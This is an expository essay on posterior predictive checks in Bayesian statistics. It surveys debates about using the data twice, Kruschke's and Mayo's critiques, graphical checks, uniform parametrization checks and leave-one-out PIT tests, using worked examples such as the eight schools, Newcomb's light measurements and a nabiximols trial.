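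A model with parallel lines can miss an effect that depends on the existing bias. Suppose that redistricting halves any bias, so that a legislature with a bias of 4 points towards the Democrats moves to 2, and one with 4 points towards the Republicans also moves to 2. The average change in the Democrats' favour is zero, and the researcher would report that redistricting has no effect. Gelman and King had not planned to test for this possibility, but found it because the graph showed them how the usual model was wrong.

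### Using the data twice

The oldest objection to posterior predictive checks is that they use the data twice, once to fit the model and again to judge it. In his exchange with Gelman, Sander Greenland compares this to testing a classifier on the examples it learned from, which makes the classifier look much better than it is.

When a model is true, ordinary p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bayarri and James Berger pointed out that posterior predictive p-values instead tend to cluster near one half, because fitting the model has already pulled its predictions towards the data. A researcher who uses 0.05 as the cutoff will therefore reject true models less than 5% of the time, but will also miss many false ones.

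For the 20 trials, the posterior predictive check is much less sensitive than an exact test. If the trials are independent, every order of seven 1s and thirteen 0s is equally probable, whatever θ is. Only 164 of the 77,520 possible orders have three or fewer switches, so the exact test gives a p-value of 0.002, about 14 times smaller than the posterior predictive 0.029. The posterior predictive p-value is larger because the simulated data sets don't all have seven 1s. About 85% of those with three or fewer switches have at most three 1s, and sequences with so few 1s tend to have few switches.

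Gelman replies that the posterior predictive p-value is a correct posterior probability, whether or not it is evenly spread between 0 and 1. It is the probability, given the data and the model, that a new data set would be more extreme than the real one. He also says that a test that rejects exactly 5% of true models doesn't interest him, since he almost never works with a true model. In his view, the checks that can hardly fail concern a feature of the data that the model fits almost automatically, so there is no misfit to find.

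Greenland thinks this doesn't answer the complaint, because the critics are asking how often the method gives a warning. His strongest example is one of Gelman's own, where the data are far outside anything the prior allowed and the check still gives no warning.

Suppose that in the training course example, the prior for the effect is a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 1, and the 50 people gain an average of 5 standard deviations, perhaps because someone typed in the second test's scores on a different scale. The posterior is centred on 4.9, so data sets simulated from it have averages of about 4.9, and the p-value is 0.31, which gives no reason for concern. If the researchers had instead drawn the effects from the prior, which is called a prior predictive check, fewer than one simulated data set in a million would have had an average as high as 5.

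Gelman answers that the two checks test different predictions. The fitted model may predict further results from the same source well, even if the prior was poor. In the eight schools example, a model can be good at predicting next year's results in the same schools but bad at predicting results in a ninth school, or the reverse.

The distinction is useful, but Greenland is right about the example. Anyone who records an average gain of 5 standard deviations needs to know that something has gone wrong. He suggests that researchers always report a prior or recalibrated check next to the posterior one, which would take little effort and settle most of the dispute. Researchers can also fit the model to one part of the data and check it on the rest. Gemma Moran, David Blei and Rajesh Ranganath found in 2024 that this detected more false models than recalibrated checks did, although it leaves less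 data for fitting the model.

### Kruschke's case for adding a model

In *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, Kruschke (2013) agrees that researchers have to check their models, but he objects to using a p-value to reject a model when there is no alternative model. He gives two examples to show that the p-value can mislead in either direction.

In one, he fits a straight line with normally distributed noise to 50 points that visibly curve upwards. To measure the curve, he adds up how far the two end points lie above the line and subtracts the corresponding sum for the two middle points. The p-value is 0.116, so the check doesn't reject the straight line. He then fits a larger model that allows for a curve and outliers. Its curvature parameter is about 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, so under this model the relationship is clearly curved.

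In the other example, he tries to discredit the larger model. He notices that the outliers seem slightly twisted around the middle of the graph, invents a test quantity to measure the twist, and gets a p-value of 0.032. But he had generated the data from this kind of model, so he had rejected a true model. An analyst can keep inventing test quantities until one gives a low p-value, or stop at the first that doesn't, depending on whether they want to reject the model.

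Kruschke concludes that researchers should skip the p-value. If they see a curve in the data, they should add a curved term to the model and estimate it. He thinks that even noticing the curve might be Bayesian, since some cognitive scientists describe perception as weighing possible patterns by how plausible they were beforehand.

Kruschke's examples are good reasons not to rely on one p-value. The first check missed a marked curve partly because outliers had inflated the straight-line model's estimate of the noise, so the curve didn't look unusual. A graph showed him both faults. But Gelman and Shalizi also want researchers to expand a model after finding a fault. The larger model has faults of its own, and estimating its parameters can't reveal a fault that none of them represents. Kruschke accepts that formal Bayesian calculations depend on the set of models the researcher has chosen,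 and that a check, someone else's model or a wish to prove a rival wrong can prompt a researcher to look further.

So the disagreement is mostly about whether to call looking at a graph Bayesian. Kruschke's suggestion about perception doesn't do much to settle this, because even if the brain does something like Bayesian inference, nobody can write down the prior that a researcher brings to a graph.

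### Mayo and error statistics

Gelman and Shalizi call their checks "non-Bayesian" and say they work as "error probes" in Mayo's sense. Mayo welcomes this in her commentary on their paper. She thinks that if Bayesian models are credible because they have passed tests that would probably have exposed their faults, then the justification comes from error statistics, not Bayes's theorem.

Researchers who never use a prior check their models in the same way. Gelman and Shalizi describe statisticians who model social networks, such as friendships. Some of their models, even at their best fit, produced two kinds of network, both very unlike the real one. The averages still matched the data because the two kinds differed from the real network in opposite directions. Simulating networks from the fitted models made the failure obvious long before anyone had a better model.

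Mayo seems right about where the justification for the checks comes from, but that doesn't make the rest of the analysis less Bayesian. In the voting study, the researchers needed a prior to get a usable slope for each state, and the check then tested the prior along with the rest of the model. Gelman's 2016 abstract presents this as good news for both sides, since people can apply the ideas of falsification and error statistics to models with informative priors.

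### Checking, revising and checking again

A researcher who looks at a graph, changes the model and looks again could have ended up with a different model if the data had been slightly different. This problem is known as the garden of forking paths. The final intervals usually don't account for these other possible models, so they are too narrow.

Expanding a model is safer than swapping one analysis for another. The voting model with a slope for each state includes the single-slope model as a special case. If the slopes had been equal, the estimated differences between states would have been small. A researcher who tests men and women separately and reports the more striking result lacks this protection.

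But the researcher still chooses how to expand the model, usually after seeing something in the data. The best remedy is fresh data, such as the other surveys that might explain New York's odd bump. Without fresh data, researchers can at least limit how many chances they give themselves to find a pattern.

Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, show how to do this with a survey of smoking among 1,760 adolescents, who answered up to six times. Before starting, Covington and Miller limited themselves to two rounds of checking and allowed a 20% total chance of rejecting a correct model, split equally between the rounds.

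- Their starting model gave each person a tendency to smoke and used nothing else. The checks showed that it was missing the effects of time and of parents' smoking, but not of sex.
- The next model included time and parents' smoking. The checks then showed that people's tendencies did not follow a bell curve.
- The last model divided people into two groups, and it passed. Nearly everyone in one of the groups never smoked regularly.

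This limits how often researchers abandon a correct model. It doesn't widen the intervals from the final model, so they may still be too narrow.

### Better graphs

Graphical checks have problems too. In *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) warn that the most popular graph, a smooth curve drawn through the data, can hide the features that a check should reveal. It blurs sudden jumps, extends past limits that the data can't cross, and spreads a spike at a single value into a wide bump.

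One example is a study of cockroaches in city apartments. Many traps caught none, so the data have a spike at zero. The software's default curve spread probability over values between whole numbers and put too much of it on small counts. A researcher could then compare two misleading curves and conclude that the model fits.

Säilynoja and colleagues recommend a few replacements. For continuous data, they often prefer a plot of 100 dots, each standing for 1% of the data, because it shows spikes and limits without smoothing. For counts with few distinct values or a spike at zero, they use a rootogram, which compares the observed number of zeros, ones, twos and so on with the range the model predicts. Its square-root vertical scale keeps rare values visible.

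Säilynoja and colleagues also suggest that software should test whether a graph represents the data accurately before anyone uses it to judge a model. For each observation, the software calculates what share of the plotted distribution lies below it. If the graph is accurate, these shares will be spread evenly between 0 and 1. This test can help fix an inaccurate graph, but it doesn't determine which graph to use, and they say that no general check reveals everything about a model's predictions.

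### Uniform parametrization checks

Covington and Miller's method addresses two other complaints, that the p-values cluster near one half and that the analyst has to devise a test quantity. If the parameter is drawn from the prior and the data are then drawn from the model, a single random draw from the posterior has the same distribution as the prior, averaged over all possible data sets. A posterior draw that would be very unusual under the prior therefore suggests that some part of the model is wrong.

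Every part of the model can be tested in the same way by converting each random quantity into a number that should be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the two-candidate coin, the posterior draw is practically certain to be 40%. Each tail then gets a random number between 0 and 0.6, and each head gets one between 0.6 and 1. If the coin's chance of heads were really 40%, the 1,000 numbers would be spread evenly, with about 40% of them above 0.6. Because there were 500 heads, half of them are above 0.6 instead.

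The translated numbers should also be independent of one another. Covington and Miller simulated 100 trials with the dependence described earlier, in which each trial usually repeats the one before. The test for evenness gave a p-value of 0.74 and the test of the prior gave 0.58, while the test for independence between neighbouring trials gave 0.000005. The method identified the failed assumption without anyone having to choose the number of switches as a test statistic.

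Covington and Miller make the same argument about Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light from 1882, two of which are far too low. *Bayesian Data Analysis* checks a bell-curve model of the measurements by looking at the smallest value. This reveals the poor fit, but Covington and Miller suspect that someone chose the smallest value because they had already seen the outliers. Their standard test for evenness gives a p-value of 0.00016 without anyone having to choose which feature of the data to check.

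With a very bad prior for the 100 trials, the model failed all three tests, which made it harder to tell which part was wrong. The value of θ was extreme under that prior, which Covington and Miller take as a sign that the researcher should improve the prior first. Combining the results from many posterior draws also has a drawback, because the draws all come from the same data.

### Leaving one observation out

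A leave-one-out check tests each prediction against an observation that was not used to fit the model. The researcher sets one observation aside, fits the model to all the others, and calculates the model's probability of a value no higher than the one set aside. Repeating this for every observation gives a set of probabilities that should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the model predicts well. A mathematical shortcut usually lets the researcher avoid refitting the model each time.

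Suppose that coaching had the same effect in all eight schools. The model fitted to all eight puts school A's result of 28 points at 0.90 on this scale. Predicting school A from the other seven puts it at 0.92, because A's own result no longer pulls the prediction towards it. The pull is small here because the model estimates only one number, but it can be large in a flexible model.

Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, prove that leave-one-out probability integral transform (LOO-PIT) values are dependent, because any two of the fitted models share almost all their data. Researchers had long treated the values as independent. The dependence is stronger when the model is flexible and the data set is small. Standard tests that ignore it often reject too few models, so they are less likely to detect a wrong one.

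Tesso and Vehtari propose three tests that allow for the dependence. They simulated 5,000 data sets for each of several settings, fitted each data set with a model flexible enough to match the truth, and counted how often each test wrongly rejected the model, against a target of 5%.

| Test | Very flexible model, 500 observations | Less flexible model, 750 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 0.2% | 0.1% |
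| Uniform parametrization check (Anderson–Darling version) | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| New general test (POT-C) | 0.6% | 6.8% |
| New test for the tails (PIET-C) | 4.8% | 5.2% |

The test for the tails rejects correct models close to 5% of the time in both columns, while the general test sometimes rejects them less often than it should. The uniform parametrization check rejects them about twice as often as it should. When Tesso and Vehtari deliberately made the models wrong, their tests usually detected the fault more often than the older ones did, especially if the data had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. But if the data had fewer extreme values than the model predicted, their tests' chance of detecting the fault fell to zero.

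They advise starting with the check that takes the least computation, which uses a single draw from the posterior, and running the others only if the model passes. For leave-one-out values, they recommend the general test by default and the test for the tails if outliers are the main worry.

### Checks in the workflow book

In *Bayesian Workflow*, Gelman and his co-authors treat checking as a routine part of building a model. Researchers can simulate from the prior before fitting the model, which would catch the average gain of 5 standard deviations in the training course. After fitting, they compare the data with simulations from the posterior and with leave-one-out predictions, expand the model where it fails, and check again. The book has a chapter on posterior predictive checks. *Stochastic learning in dogs* (Gelman, 2022) gives the chapter's code, which analyses a 1955 data set on how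 dogs learn over repeated trials.

The book also uses a trial of nabiximols, a treatment for cannabis dependence. The 128 participants took either the drug or a placebo, and every four weeks they reported how many of the previous 28 days they had used illicit cannabis. The simplest model treats each day as a separate coin toss, with a different coin for each person. But days of use may come in runs, as the 1s did in the 20 trials, and a person's habits may change from month to month. The number of days would then vary more than the coin-toss model allows. A model with one more parameter for this extra variation fits the data well.
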